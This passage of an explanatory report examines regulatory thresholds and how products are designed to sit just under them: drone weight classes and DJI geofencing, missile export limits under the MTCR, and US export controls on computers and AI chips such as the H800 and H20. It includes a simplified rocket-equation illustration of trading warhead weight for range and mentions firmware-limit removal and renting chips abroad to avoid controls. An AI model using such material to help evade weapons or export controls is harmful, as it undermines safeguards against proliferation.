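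Owners can also take a drone over the limit by fitting a larger battery. DJI sells one for the Mini 5 Pro that weighs 117 g instead of 71 g and extends the maximum flight time to 52 minutes. It brings the drone to about 296 g. On the task force's assumptions, a falling drone of that weight has 117 joules of kinetic energy, 40 per cent more than one of 250 g. DJI does not offer this battery in Europe and tells buyers elsewhere to check whether they must register or take an exam. Swapping a battery takes seconds and needs no tools, so this ceiling is much easier to exceed than the one on an e-bike.

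By 2025 DJI was building drones so close to the 250 g limit that normal manufacturing variation put some over it. The Mini 5 Pro's specification allows 4 g either way, and DroneXL (2025) reported that many units weighed 252 or 253 g. An official at the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) replied that the relevant standard allows a tolerance of 3 per cent, so the drone could weigh about 257 g and keep its class. TechRadar's *Is the DJI Mini 5 Pro really a legal nightmare?* reports that British, Canadian and American regulators said they allow no tolerance. The American limit is 0.55 pounds, or 249.48 g, so even a Mini 5 Pro at its advertised weight is too heavy to fly over people in the FAA's lightest category.

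### Speed and height limits in European drones

Under EU Regulation 2019/945, makers put a class mark on each drone, and the mark depends on limits they must build in as well as on weight.

| Class | Weight | Built-in limits | What the rules ask of the pilot |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| C0 | Under 250 g | 19 m/s, 120 m high | Read the manual; register if the drone has a camera |
| C1 | Under 900 g, or under 80 joules to the head | 19 m/s, 120 m high | Register, pass an online exam, use Remote ID |
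| C2 | Under 4 kg | 120 m high, plus a slow mode of 3 m/s | Pass a further exam to fly near people |
| C3 | Under 25 kg | 120 m high | Pass the online exam and stay well away from people |

The flight controller, a small onboard computer, estimates height from air pressure and satellite signals and stops the climb at the limit, even if the pilot keeps holding the stick up. But it measures height from the take-off point, while the law limits height above the ground. A pilot who launches from a clifftop 100 m above a valley can fly out to 220 m above the valley floor without reaching the firmware's limit. Hobbyists have also long traded programs that remove such limits from DJI drones, since the limits are set in software.

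In class C1 the EU uses the American task force's 80-joule limit but counts only the energy that reaches the head, as Stockwell and Schulman had urged. Most makers can take the simpler route of keeping a drone below 900 g, and DJI's models bunched there too. Its Mavic 2 Pro weighed 907 g. The Mavic 3, released after the EU set its classes, weighed 895 g, and the version for film-makers weighed 899 g. EASA's *Drones for EU Operations* lists both in C1. The later Mavic 3 Pro, with a third camera, weighed 958 g, so DJI was willing to exceed 900 g when buyers valued the extra capability enough.

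### DJI's no-fly zones

DJI also built in a limit that no law required. From 2013 its drones compared their satellite position with a map and would not take off in or enter certain areas, such as those around major airports, unless the owner obtained an unlocking code. AVweb's *FAA Drone Recommendations Released* suggested in 2015 that this geofencing might make registration less critical to aviation safety, which is an argument for lighter rules in return for a ceiling.

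In January 2025 DJI replaced the enforced zones in the United States with warnings that a pilot can dismiss, as it had done in several European countries a year earlier. The company argued that regulators hold the operator responsible for where a drone flies and that the FAA did not require geofencing. It also said that Remote ID now made enforcement easier and that waiting for unlocking codes had delayed emergency services and commercial pilots.

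Schulman, who had left DJI by then, was one of the critics. He said years of evidence showed that automatic geofencing had contributed significantly to aviation safety. The timing also looked bad, because days earlier a drone had struck a firefighting aircraft over the Los Angeles wildfires and made a hole in its wing. The drone pilot's lawyers later cited his reliance on its geofencing, which had failed to stop him. The case supports both sides, since the feature had not worked, but at least one pilot had trusted it instead of checking the official restrictions.

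DJI's argument about Remote ID is weakest for its most popular products, because American hobbyists with drones under 250 g do not have to use it. The responsibility argument is stronger for professionals, who check airspace as part of the job, than for someone flying a drone they got as a gift. An app update also applied the change to drones that people already owned. If a regulator had given those drones lighter rules because of the zones, it would have had to withdraw the lighter rules or accept the loss of the safeguard.

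### From 250 grams to 100

Japan was the first of these governments to conclude that its weight threshold no longer worked. When legislators chose 200 g, drones below it were mostly indoor toys with weak motors and poor range, according to DroneDJ. MLIT's *Handbook for Unmanned Aircraft Registration* (2022) explains that lighter models had since improved and some could fly stably outdoors. Since 20 June 2022, anyone flying a drone of 100 g or more outdoors has had to register it, so DJI's 199 g model lost the advantage of weighing less than 200 g.

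Britain followed on 1 January 2026, when its aviation regulator, the CAA, lowered the threshold for its mandatory free online theory test from 250 g to 100 g. The CAA estimates that the change affects up to 500,000 flyers. Owners of drones between 100 and 250 g must also register, but CAA guidance makes this optional if the drone has no camera.

The European Commission's *Action Plan on Drone and Counter Drone Security* (2026) proposes to extend registration and identification to all drones above 100 g. DroneXL (2026) says this would cover nearly every consumer drone. The Commission planned to present the package by the third quarter of 2026, according to DRONELIFE (2026).

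The FAA had not changed its 0.55-pound line when TechRadar asked about it in September 2025. The main American change since then concerns trade. *Trump's drone tariffs hit 100%, Europe capped at 15%* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that from 3 September 2026, import duties of up to 100 per cent apply to drones over 25 kg and to any with thermal imaging.

### Privacy, spying and weapons

Weight is still a good proxy for the harm the task force had in mind, because a light drone that falls on someone does less damage than a heavy one, whatever camera it carries. If the DJI paper was even half right, 250 g leaves a generous margin. Some task force members criticized the limit in 2015 because they thought it would cover toys.

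Weight is almost useless as a measure of privacy risk. A Mini 5 Pro can film a neighbour's garden in far more detail than a 2019 drone of almost the same weight, and a heavy drone without a camera cannot film at all. The British exemption for drones without cameras and the European registration rule for C0 drones both address this directly.

Weight partly indicates how useful a drone is as a weapon, because a light drone cannot lift much. The task force's 250 g limit included any payload, which leaves little room for explosives. Governments apply a separate limit on payload and range to exports of large military drones. But a small drone can still find a target for a heavier weapon, or shut an airport by appearing near it. The Commission warns in its plan that even basic off-the-shelf models can fly over strategic sites with minimal effort, and lists disrupted airports and power plants among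 recent incidents.

Lowering the line to 100 g makes owners easier to identify but does not make such flights less dangerous. It should deter careless pilots but not spies or saboteurs, who can ignore the register. The Commission also wants to make drones unable to fly unless they are registered, and to study geofencing, which DJI had just abandoned. But it describes geofencing as a way to stop compliant drones from entering sensitive areas by accident. For pilots who enter on purpose, the plan calls for detecting drones and stopping them in flight.

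## Missiles and large drones under the 300-kilometre rule

The payload and range limit on exports of large drones began as a rule about nuclear missiles. In 1987 the United States and six allies set up the Missile Technology Control Regime (MTCR), whose members agree to restrict exports of missiles and the parts and know-how for making them. It is an informal arrangement, not a treaty, and it has no inspectors. Each of the 35 member governments applies the shared rules through its own export licences, and the members can change those rules only if all of them agree.

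### Why 500 kilograms and 300 kilometres

The regime's top category, Category I, covers any rocket or unmanned aircraft that can deliver at least 500 kg to a distance of at least 300 km. Speier (1997), a former Pentagon official who helped negotiate the regime, explained in a *Prepared Statement* to a US Senate committee that a relatively unsophisticated nuclear warhead weighs about 500 kg, and that 300 km is the strategic distance in the most compact regions where a country might use nuclear missiles. Both numbers are therefore based on a particular harm, unlike the 25 km/h limit on European e-bikes.

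These limits work less well for chemical and biological weapons, which can be much lighter than a crude nuclear bomb. According to *The Missile Technology Control Regime and Shifting Proliferation Challenges* in Arms Control Today, members later began to require licences for missiles with a range of 300 km or more, whatever their payload. These missiles now fall into Category II.

| Complete rocket or unmanned aircraft | Usual treatment of an export |
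| --- | --- |
| Category I: at least 500 kg to at least 300 km | Strong presumption that the government refuses |
| Category II: at least 300 km with a smaller payload | Government decides case by case |
| Range under 300 km | Mostly outside the regime |

Under the MTCR's *Guidelines for Transfer*, governments authorise Category I exports only "on rare occasions", with binding guarantees from the buyer's government. They do not authorise exports of Category I production plants at all. The presumption of refusal applies regardless of purpose, so calling a missile a space rocket does not help the seller. Governments should also presume refusal for missiles below the Category I threshold if they judge that the buyer wants them to deliver weapons of mass destruction.

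### Trading payload for range

A missile has no single range, because the same fuel throws a light warhead further than a heavy one. A short-range ballistic missile burns its fuel early in the flight and then coasts like a thrown stone. Ignoring air resistance and the pull of gravity during the burn, its speed when the fuel runs out is

v = u × ln(m₀ / m₁)

Here u is the exhaust speed, m₀ is the mass at launch and m₁ is the mass left when the fuel has gone. The missile lands roughly v²/g away, where g is gravitational acceleration. The payload is part of both masses, so cutting it raises m₀/m₁ and therefore the speed v.

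Two hypothetical missiles each have a body and engine weighing 1,000 kg and an exhaust speed of 2,300 metres per second. Missile A holds 1,600 kg of fuel and missile B holds 1,750 kg.

| Payload | Range of missile A | Range of missile B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 800 kg | 220 km | 250 km |
| 500 kg | 280 km | 320 km |
| 250 kg | 370 km | 410 km |
| 100 kg | 430 km | 490 km |

Only missile B is in Category I, because it carries 150 kg of extra fuel. Its maker could obscure this by fitting a 250 kg warhead and advertising a range of 410 km. The missile would then appear to belong in Category II, but a buyer could still fit a 500 kg warhead and send it 320 km. The MTCR's *Equipment, Software and Technology Annex* (2024) therefore commits governments to consider how range can be traded for payload when they review an export.

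China rated its M-11 missile at about 280 km with a warhead of about 800 kg, but with a 500 kg warhead it could fly past 300 km. Wolfsthal (1994), in *U.S. and Chinese Views on Proliferation*, recounts that the United States imposed sanctions in August 1993 over the sale of M-11 components to Pakistan. It agreed to lift them in October 1994, when China promised not to export surface-to-surface missiles that the regime controls. The two governments defined these missiles by their inherent capability, so the seller's rating no longer determined whether a missile was covered.

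Fitting a heavier warhead is not always simple. A paper published by the Nautilus Institute, a security think tank, calculated that an American ship-based interceptor, designed to destroy missiles in flight, could travel about 2,500 km to a target on the ground but only 261 km with a 500 kg payload. The added weight would also shift the interceptor's centre of mass and could make it unstable in the air. The paper still concludes that this defensive weapon might belong in Category I, because the model has uncertainties and a simple engine upgrade may be possible.

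Cruise missiles fly under power for most of the journey, so a maker can also understate their range by choosing an inefficient flight path. A missile that flies low burns more fuel per kilometre because the air is thicker near the ground. The regime did not define range or payload for its first 15 years. Speier told Arms Control Today in 2002 (*MTCR Closes Some Loopholes*) that some members had calculated ranges at inefficient altitudes and argued that certain cruise missiles therefore qualified for export.

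In September 2002 the members agreed to measure range on the most fuel-efficient flight. The current definition is also based on a one-way trip with full tanks, regardless of operational restrictions or the reach of data links. A missile's official range therefore stays the same even if the buyer promises to fly it low or its radio link fades after 200 km.

### Missiles built for 280 and 290 kilometres

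Makers still design missiles to fall just under the limits, as chipmakers would later do with processors for the Chinese market. Russia's army has the Iskander-M, a ballistic missile with a range of about 500 km. The export version, the Iskander-E, has an advertised range of 280 km and a 480 kg warhead, which puts it 7 per cent under the 300 km limit and 4 per cent under the 500 kg limit.

Outsiders cannot easily tell how much of the difference lies in the rocket and how much in its settings. A buyer would struggle to get around a smaller motor, but might be able to change a limit in the guidance software. A missile with only a software limit should arguably be judged by its full range, since the definition rests on design characteristics. But the exporting government makes that judgement, mostly out of public view. Vann Van Diepen, who led US government work on the regime from 1991 to 2006,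 calls it "a secretive regime bound by strict confidentiality" in his foreword to Speier's *The Missile Technology Control Regime* (1995).

BrahMos, a supersonic cruise missile that India and Russia developed together, had a stated range of 290 km. Russia belonged to the regime and India did not, and a range under 300 km kept the missile out of both categories. India joined in June 2016. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation suggests that one reason may have been that membership would help to legitimise its existing long-range missiles. In March 2017 India tested a BrahMos with a range of more than 400 km, and the missile's developers have since worked on a version that would reach about 800 km.

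Nine months is very little time to design a longer-range missile. Either the original BrahMos could already fly further than 290 km or the engineers had prepared the changes beforehand, and in both cases the 290 km figure had more to do with export policy than with what they could build. India's membership meant that Russia now had a fellow member as its partner, but it did not change how the regime classed the missile. The BrahMos warhead weighs 200 to 300 kg, which points to Category II at the longer range, and the guidelines apply to exports to members too. When India sold BrahMos to the Philippines, which is not a member, it supplied the 290 km version.

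### How large drones came under a missile rule

The regime's drafters covered drones on purpose. The annex lists target drones and reconnaissance drones alongside cruise missiles, and Speier told the senators that drones and cruise missiles were interchangeable. The drafters did not foresee how useful large, slow drones would become for surveillance and air strikes, or how many governments would want to buy them.

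The American MQ-9 Reaper can carry about 1,700 kg and fly about 1,850 km, more than three times the regime's payload threshold and six times its range threshold. An F-16 fighter can carry several times as much, but the regime excludes manned aircraft.

Ford (2020), in *The New U.S. Policy on UAS Exports*, made the official case for change as a US assistant secretary of state. He argued that many modern drones (unmanned aerial systems, or UAS) meet the 1987 definition without posing the nuclear threat that prompted it. He also argued that members of the regime were refusing to sell them while non-members sold whatever they wished, so the market was going to the least careful suppliers. The Congressional Research Service's *U.S.-Proposed Missile Technology Control Regime Changes* (2025) gives some support for this. It lists only fellow members (Britain, France, Germany and Italy) as buyers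 of American Category I drones, and it cites reports that two non-members, China and the United Arab Emirates, also export such drones. An Emirati official denied that his country did so.

### The speed test of 2020

In March 2018 the United States proposed that members treat drones with a top speed below 800 km/h, other than cruise missiles, as if they were in Category II. According to Ford, known cruise missiles, hypersonic vehicles and most unmanned combat jets fly faster than that. Speed is also easy to verify, since airworthiness standards already set a never-exceed speed for aircraft. During the talks the United States offered to lower the limit to 700 km/h and exclude stealth drones, but after more than two years some members still had not agreed.

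The United States then applied the 800 km/h test to its own exports in July 2020. Ford argued that the rules allowed this because members had mistaken a presumption of denial for a ban, and a presumption can be overcome, as the presumption of innocence can in a criminal trial. American officials would still review each sale, buyers could not arm an unarmed drone without US permission, and the ban on exporting production plants stayed in place. The Biden administration kept the policy.

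*U.S. Reinterprets MTCR Rules* (Kimball, 2020) collects the objections to the 2020 policy. The regime depends on voluntary restraint, so critics feared that other drone and missile makers would write their own exceptions. Senator Bob Menendez said the change made American weapons more likely to go to human rights abusers. Rachel Stohl of the Stimson Center, a research institute, doubted that it would even win sales, because buyers were turning to smaller drones that had never been in Category I. Shephard's *How the evolving MQ-9B is opening new markets for GA-ASI* puts signed deals for a newer relative of the Reaper at $12 billion. Large drones are still in demand, but the total does not show how much of that demand the 2020 policy created.

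Whether speed is a good proxy depends on the weapon. A slow drone is a poor way to get a nuclear bomb past air defences, which supports Ford. Low speed is less reassuring for chemical or biological agents, which some observers fear hostile groups could spread from drones. There is also a dispute over whether a buyer could turn a drone into a cruise missile or use its technology to build one. The Congressional Research Service notes that RAND, an American research organisation, played down this risk in 2014 and 2018. The Service considers the speed test's effect on the spread of weapons unclear.

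### Treating drones like fighter jets

On 15 September 2025 the State Department announced that it would review drone exports much as it does exports of manned fighters. Reuters' *US reinterprets arms control pact to ease military drone exports* (2025) reports that this would clear the way for Saudi Arabia to buy more than 100 Reapers. The Reaper had been slow enough to pass the speed test since 2020, so the older policy had evidently not removed every obstacle. *Revising Missile Controls Is Necessary to Help Allies*, from the American think tank CSIS, reports that companies and foreign buyers did not think it worthwhile to apply because they believed Washington would refuse them anyway, which may have been one remaining obstacle.

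The comparison with fighters is somewhat persuasive. If the United States will sell an ally an F-16, it is hard to see why selling it a less capable drone would be more dangerous. Supporters add that allies who cannot buy American drones will buy them from someone else. *U.S. Reinterprets MTCR Rules to Fast Track Drone Sales* (Kuramitsu, 2025) quotes an unnamed official who said the policy would stop the United States "ceding that space to Turkey and China".

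A cruise missile is also an unmanned aircraft. The 2020 policy separated cruise missiles from other unmanned aircraft with a number that anyone could check, whereas the 2025 policy, as officials described it, relies on case-by-case judgement. In effect, a regulator has left the limit unchanged but relabelled a product that exceeded it.

Officials can still refuse to export large drones. Kuramitsu cites a Reuters report that the United States had not sold or donated them to Ukraine, for fear that the technology would fall into enemy hands. But other governments can adopt the reasoning behind looser controls without being as cautious. In 2018 Van Diepen warned that looser controls on drones could legitimise looser controls on ballistic and cruise missiles with conventional warheads, since armed forces increasingly use those in ordinary wars.

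American policy has continued to loosen. In August 2026 the Commerce Department eased a separate set of controls on drones with both civilian and military uses, raising the flight time at which national security controls begin from 30 minutes to three hours, according to Arnold & Porter's *BIS Issues Final Rule Easing Drone Export Controls* (2026). The Russian state news agency RIA Novosti reports that a defence-industrial strategy published by the White House the same month leaves open a further easing of missile-technology limits for close allies. If that easing covered missiles as well as drones, it would be the step that Van Diepen feared.

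## Export limits on computers and AI chips

The US Commerce Department, which eased the drone controls in August 2026, has also limited the speed of exported computers for more than thirty years. The missile regime's 500 kg limit is still sensible because a crude nuclear warhead weighs about what it did in 1987. Computers, however, get faster so quickly that a limit written for supercomputers soon covers office machines.

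### A line that rose a thousandfold in ten years

In the 1990s the department rated computers by their peak speed, in millions of theoretical operations per second (MTOPS). Exporters needed a licence for computers above a certain rating, and from 1996 that threshold depended on the destination. China, Russia and India were among the roughly 50 countries in the second most restricted group. *High Performance Computers and Export Control Policy* (McLoughlin and Fergusson, 2006) traces the changes for the US Congress.

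| Date | Rating above which a civilian buyer in China or Russia needed a licence (MTOPS) |
| --- | --- |
| 1992 | 195 |
| 1994 | 1,500 |
| 1996 | 7,000 |
| July 1999 | 12,300 |
| February 2000 | 20,000 |
| August 2000 | 28,000 |
| January 2001 | 85,000 |
| January 2002 | 190,000 |

The limit doubled about once a year because officials based it on what was on sale. GAO's *System for Controlling Exports of High Performance Computing Is Ineffective* (2000), a report by Congress's auditors, explains the choice of 28,000. The industry expected an eight-processor machine rated at 26,000 to be widely available by early 2001, so the government set the limit slightly above that. The 190,000 limit matched a popular server with 32 of Intel's new Itanium processors.

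The law also required the president to tell Congress about every possible military use of the computers newly freed from export limits. GAO counted 172 such uses at ratings up to 28,000, but the president's report listed only 22 of them. Nobody had worked out which countries could put the computers to those uses. The F-22 fighter had been designed on a computer rated at 958, so the export limit had risen far above the speed at which a computer becomes useful to an arms maker. By 2004 an ordinary new desktop was rated at 6,000 to 12,000.

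That was not necessarily a disaster, because weapons designers needed more than speed. McLoughlin and Fergusson point out that the first atomic bombs were designed with slide rules, and that simulating a nuclear explosion takes secret data from real tests. But it meant that the rating now reflected what the government thought it could still control, and had little to do with danger.

From 1996 to 2000, US export rules set a lower performance limit for military buyers than for civilian ones in countries such as Russia and China, which gave military buyers a reason to pose as civilians or buy through intermediaries. Russia reportedly evaded the rules to install 16 IBM computers at the laboratory that designed the Soviet hydrogen bomb. A Hong Kong distributor sold a Sun Microsystems computer without a licence to a weapons research institute run by the Chinese army. In August 2000 the US government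 abolished the distinction between military and civilian buyers.

### Clusters and the new measure of 2006

Linking computers together undermined the limits more than false customers did. Anyone could use network cables to connect ordinary computers into a cluster that split a calculation between them. By 1999 people had built clusters rated at about 70,000 MTOPS from parts on general sale, two and a half times the limit the government chose the following year. GAO printed photographs of two clusters, one at an American university and one at a research centre in India. It also quoted a warning from Lawrence Livermore, a US nuclear weapons laboratory, that ignoring clusters "leads to a false sense of security".

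A cluster was less useful than its rating suggested. Staff at Los Alamos, another weapons laboratory, told the auditors that clusters were easier to build than to run, because without a vendor's software people had to schedule hundreds of jobs and move the data by hand. But such software tends to improve, and the advantage of a purpose-built machine shrank.

In 1998 GAO recommended a study of physically modifying computers bound for the restricted countries so that nobody could upgrade them past the performance limit. The Commerce and Defense departments never examined the idea, so the government passed up one chance to try a limit enforced by design. Another proposal was to restrict the switches and cables that connect the computers in a cluster, but other countries sold those cheaply.

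In 2006 the United States and its partners in the Wassenaar Arrangement, a group of 40 countries that coordinate export controls, replaced the measure itself. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of New Formula for Calculating Computer Performance* (2006), issued by the Commerce agency that runs these controls, says that MTOPS could overstate the scientific power of ordinary machines by as much as a factor of two. The reason was that it counted arithmetic on short, imprecise numbers, which cheap processors do very fast for video and sound. The new measure, Adjusted Peak Performance, counts only arithmetic on numbers at least 64 bits long:

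APP = W₁R₁ + W₂R₂ + … + WₙRₙ

A computer's score was the sum of its processors' speeds, in trillions of 64-bit operations a second, each multiplied by 0.9 for vector processors and 0.3 for all others. Vector processors apply one instruction to a long list of numbers, which suits weapons research well. A computer needed an export licence if its score was above 0.75.

The formula's most surprising feature is how it treats clusters. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *A Practitioner's Guide to Adjusted Peak Performance* (2006) gives worked examples, two of which use the same AMD processor.

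| Machine | Processors counted | Rating |
| --- | --- | --- |
| AMD servers linked by Ethernet, any number of them | 4 (one server) | 0.006 |
| Cray XT3: 1,024 AMD processors on Cray's own network | 1,024 | 1.6 |
| Cray X1E: 1,024 vector processors on Cray's own network | 1,024 | 16.6 |

An Ethernet cluster of 10,000 AMD processors would have counted as four processors, while a Cray with 481 of them exceeded the limit. The agency had stopped trying to limit the pooling of processors and still controlled only machines with special networks, which few companies could make. That was probably realistic, since Chinese clusters already ranked among the world's 500 fastest computers.

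The guide also accepted a ceiling that the maker could lift. Some computers came with part of their speed switched off until the customer paid for it. The agency rated them at their speed on leaving the factory, provided that only the manufacturer or its agent could switch on the rest. Any later increase required a new rating.

This formula gave a rating of zero to any chip that could not do 64-bit arithmetic, however fast it was, and in 2006 there was little reason to object. But neural networks work well with low-precision numbers, and the chips that train them do most of their work in 16 or 8 bits, so the formula left out the speed that matters most for AI.

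### October 2022: two limits joined by "and"

In October 2022 the United States restricted the sale of advanced AI chips to China, citing their potential use in nuclear weapons design, surveillance and military planning. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022) set two thresholds, and a chip needed a licence, which the government would normally refuse, only if it met both.

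One part was the computing rate, which was a chip's operations per second, in trillions, multiplied by the length in bits of the numbers it worked on. The limit was 4,800, which a chip could reach with 600 trillion 8-bit operations a second or 300 trillion 16-bit ones. This measure was later called Total Processing Performance (TPP). The other part was the speed at which the chip exchanged data with other chips, and the limit was 600 gigabytes a second (GB/s).

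The second part targeted the pooling of many chips. A large model does not fit on one chip, so developers split the training across thousands, which must exchange partial results at every step. Chips with slow connections spend more time waiting for these results. Nvidia's A100, then the standard AI chip, had a TPP of 4,992 and a connection speed of exactly 600, so the limits closely matched its specifications.

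Within weeks Nvidia was offering China the A800, an A100 with its chip-to-chip connection speed cut by a third. The H800, a reduced version of the newer H100, followed.

| Nvidia chip | TPP | Chip-to-chip speed (GB/s) | Memory speed (GB/s) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A100 | 4,992 | 600 | 2,000 |
| A800 | 4,992 | 400 | 2,000 |
| H100 | 15,800 | 900 | 3,350 |
| H800 | 15,800 | 400 | 3,350 |
| H20 | 2,368 | 900 | 4,000 |
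| H200 | 15,800 | 900 | 4,800 |

The rule restricted only chips that exceeded both of its limits, so a chip under one could legally exceed the other by any amount. The H800 computed more than three times as fast as the speed limit and was still legal to export.

The agency had foreseen unlocking more clearly than substitution. Its rule covered chips that "have or are programmable to have" the restricted connection speed, so a limit that a buyer could undo with new software would not have exempted a chip. Nvidia said that nobody could reprogram the A800 to exceed the limit.

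### What DeepSeek did with capped chips

In December 2024 the Chinese company DeepSeek showed how little the slower connections had hindered training. It trained its V3 model on 2,048 H800s for roughly two months, or about 2.8 million chip-hours, and put the cost at $5.6 million at rental prices. That figure covers only the final run, not the earlier research and failed experiments. In January 2025 the company released R1, a reasoning model built on V3 that came close to OpenAI's best public reasoning model on many tests.

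DeepSeek's engineers worked around the limit in several ways. They fitted each server with fast network cards to make up for the slow links between its chips. They set aside 20 of the 132 processing units on every chip to manage the traffic. They also chose a design that uses only about a twentieth of the model's 671 billion weights for any one word, which reduces both the arithmetic and the data to be moved.

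This is good evidence that a cap on connections alone was a weak ceiling, since a capable team with enough chips could engineer around it. It is weaker evidence against limits on chips in general. DeepSeek had the H800s because they were legal for a year, and each computed as fast as the H100s that American companies were using. Its founder, Liang Wenfeng, said in 2024 that the company's problem had never been money but the ban on advanced chips. Introl's *BIS Export Policy Shift*, a blog post from a data-centre contractor, cites data suggesting that the gap in total computing power between the United States and China has widened under the controls. That is compatible with DeepSeek's success, because clever engineering gets more from each chip and having more chips multiplies the gain.

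### October 2023: a limit on density

A year after the first rule, the agency dropped the connection test and required a licence for any data-centre chip with a TPP of 4,800 or more, which included the A800 and H800. It also added a test of performance density, which is a chip's TPP divided by the area of its silicon in square millimetres. The agency, quoted in the trade publication Export Compliance Daily, wanted this test to prevent companies from "simply purchasing a larger number of smaller datacenter AI chips" that together equal a restricted one.

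| TPP | Density | Sale to China |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 4,800 or more | Any | Licence, normally refused |
| 1,600 to 4,800 | 5.92 or more | Licence, normally refused |
| 2,400 to 4,800 | 1.6 to 5.92 | Exporter must notify the agency first |
| 1,600 to 2,400 | 3.2 to 5.92 | Exporter must notify the agency first |
| Anything else | | No licence needed under this rule |

The density test makes pooling expensive. To sell a chip with a TPP of 2,300 without notifying the agency, a maker must keep its density below 3.2. The chip therefore needs at least 2,300 / 3.2 = 719 square millimetres of silicon, which is close to the largest size that factories can make and nearly as much as the maker's best chip uses.

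Nvidia responded with the H20. It performs 296 trillion 8-bit operations a second, which gives a TPP of 296 × 8 = 2,368, 1.3 per cent below the 2,400 line. Its silicon measures 814 square millimetres, the same as the H100's, so its density is 2,368 / 814 = 2.9. These figures put it in the bottom row of the table. Matching the computing rate of one H100 would take nearly seven H20s. The new line therefore limited the training of large models from scratch much better than the old one did.

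### The speed the rule did not limit

The H20 had faster memory than the H100, and memory speed often determines how quickly a chip can run a finished model. To produce each token (a word or piece of a word), a chip has to read the model's weights from memory and do a little arithmetic with each. A model with 70 billion weights stored in 8 bits each takes up 70 GB. The H20 reads 4,000 GB a second, so it needs 17.5 milliseconds to read the weights, and the arithmetic, about 140 billion operations, takes half a millisecond. The H100 does the arithmetic faster but needs 21 milliseconds to read the weights. Counting only the reading time, the H20 would produce about 57 tokens a second and the H100 about 48.

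Real services handle many users at once, so the chip can read the model's weights from memory once for all of them. Arithmetic then takes up more of the time, and the H100 regains some or all of its lead, as it does when a model reads a long document. Even so, a chip with 15 per cent of the H100's computing rate could rival it at an important part of running a model.

The omission matters more now that gains in AI come increasingly from reinforcement learning and long chains of reasoning. Both require a model to produce enormous amounts of text, so fast output helps developers improve models as well as serve customers. The proxy captured the danger reasonably well when the agency chose it, but developers have since changed how they build models.

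The agency extended its limits to memory in stages. In December 2024 it restricted sales to China of high-speed memory sold on its own, but not memory already packaged with a chip like the H20. In April 2025 the government told Nvidia that it needed a licence to sell China the H20 or any other chip with the same memory or connection speed. Nvidia wrote off $4.5 billion, mostly for stock it could no longer sell.

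### The H20 and H200 decisions

Within three months the US government reversed itself and said it would license the H20. In August 2025 Nvidia agreed to pay the government 15 per cent of its revenue from H20 sales to China. By then the Chinese authorities were discouraging companies from buying the chip, partly because they feared it contained hidden controls.

In December 2025 President Trump announced that Nvidia could sell China the H200, a chip with a TPP more than three times the 4,800 line. *BIS Revises License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities*, a note by the law firm Baker McKenzie, describes the rule that put this into effect on 15 January 2026. The agency now considers such exports case by case if the exporter meets strict conditions, which include certifying that American buyers have enough supply, having an independent laboratory in the United States test the chips,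 and checking who the customers are and who will use the chips remotely.

The rule covers chips with a TPP below 21,000 and memory slower than 6,500 GB/s. The limits now include memory speed, but they again seem to have been set to fit particular products. AMD's MI325X, which qualifies along with the H200, has a TPP of about 20,900. Unlike the October 2023 limits, the rule also caps the number of units sold, restricting Chinese purchases of a product to half the volume sold in the United States.

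The H20's history gives companies a reason not to build weaker products in return for lighter rules. Nvidia designed the chip to stay under a published limit, but the government stopped its sale in April 2025 and nine months later made it possible to sell a chip with nearly seven times the computing rate. Supporters of the April decision could fairly reply that the H20 complied with the wording of the rule and defeated part of its purpose. Because chips take years to design and the government can change a limit quickly, makers will design to a limit only if they expect the lighter treatment to last.

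### Renting chips abroad

A Chinese company that could not import a chip could still use one in another country. In May 2026 the Bureau of Industry and Security (2026) issued guidance that companies with headquarters or an ultimate parent in China need a licence wherever they operate. Quartz (2026) reported that the requirement dated from 2023 and that the question was whether Chinese AI companies had been acquiring chips through operations in countries such as Malaysia. The guidance dealt with Chinese buyers, so it did not stop a Malaysian company from buying the chips and renting a Chinese company access to them over the internet.

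A rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 is meant to prevent companies from getting round the existing restrictions by using data centres in third countries, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026). Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that anyone exporting or reselling advanced chips, anywhere in the world, needs a licence if they know that the chips will go into a data centre that provides "significant" computing power to companies based in China or in other countries under a US arms embargo. Significant means a combined total processing performance (TPP) above 12 million.

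| Chip | TPP of one chip | Number that reaches 12 million |
| --- | --- | --- |
| H20 | 2,368 | 5,068 |
| A100 | 4,992 | 2,404 |
| H100 or H200 | 15,800 | about 760 |
| B200 (Nvidia, 2024) | 40,000 | 300 |

This limit applies to the combined TPP of all the chips, unlike the TPP limits on single chips. DeepSeek's 2,048 H800s had a combined TPP of about 32 million, so a Chinese company renting the same cluster abroad would now be well over the limit. It could instead rent 760 of these chips and spend five months on a training run that took DeepSeek two. A limit of this kind delays the training of a model of a given size, and better training methods shorten the delay.

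The agency also tried to stop companies from splitting one data centre into several to evade the limit. It adds together the chips in "linked data centers", meaning sites networked to share work and data as a unified whole. According to Morrison Foerster, operators with several sites may want to separate the computers that serve Chinese customers from the rest. A customer could perhaps still rent just under the limit from several unconnected companies. That would be awkward for training one model, because the sites would have to exchange data constantly, but it would work well for running copies of a finished model.

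Other provisions deal with what happens to chips after their first sale. A data centre that starts with other customers and later takes on Chinese ones may need a licence to do so. Data centres that already serve Chinese companies above the limit have 90 days to get one. The rule also requires licences for exports to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, because buyers there might pass chips on. American-owned customers in those countries are exempt.

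Enforcement depends on what the seller knows, and a chip distributor cannot easily see who rents time on a machine two years after selling it. The agency will take comments on the rule until 19 January 2027, and Morrison Foerster expects the threshold and the method of adding up sites to be among the main points of dispute.

The House of Representatives passed a bill to address the same gap, the Remote Access Security Act, by 369 votes to 22, according to Introl. It would extend export-control law to remote access itself, whereas the November rule covers renting only indirectly, through the sale of the chips. A law would also be harder to withdraw than an agency rule. The Chip Security Act, introduced in 2025, would require exported AI chips to have a way to confirm their location, which would help officials find smuggled chips. Any bill not enacted by early January 2027, when this Congress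 ends, will lapse.

### Limits built into the chips

All these thresholds sort chips by speed, but fast chips are also useful for harmless work. A hospital training a small model on its own scans might buy the same chip as a laboratory training a model to rival the world's best. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (October 2023) asked engineers to propose a design-enforced limit that would separate the two uses, and suggested that chips with such a limit could be exempt from the rules.

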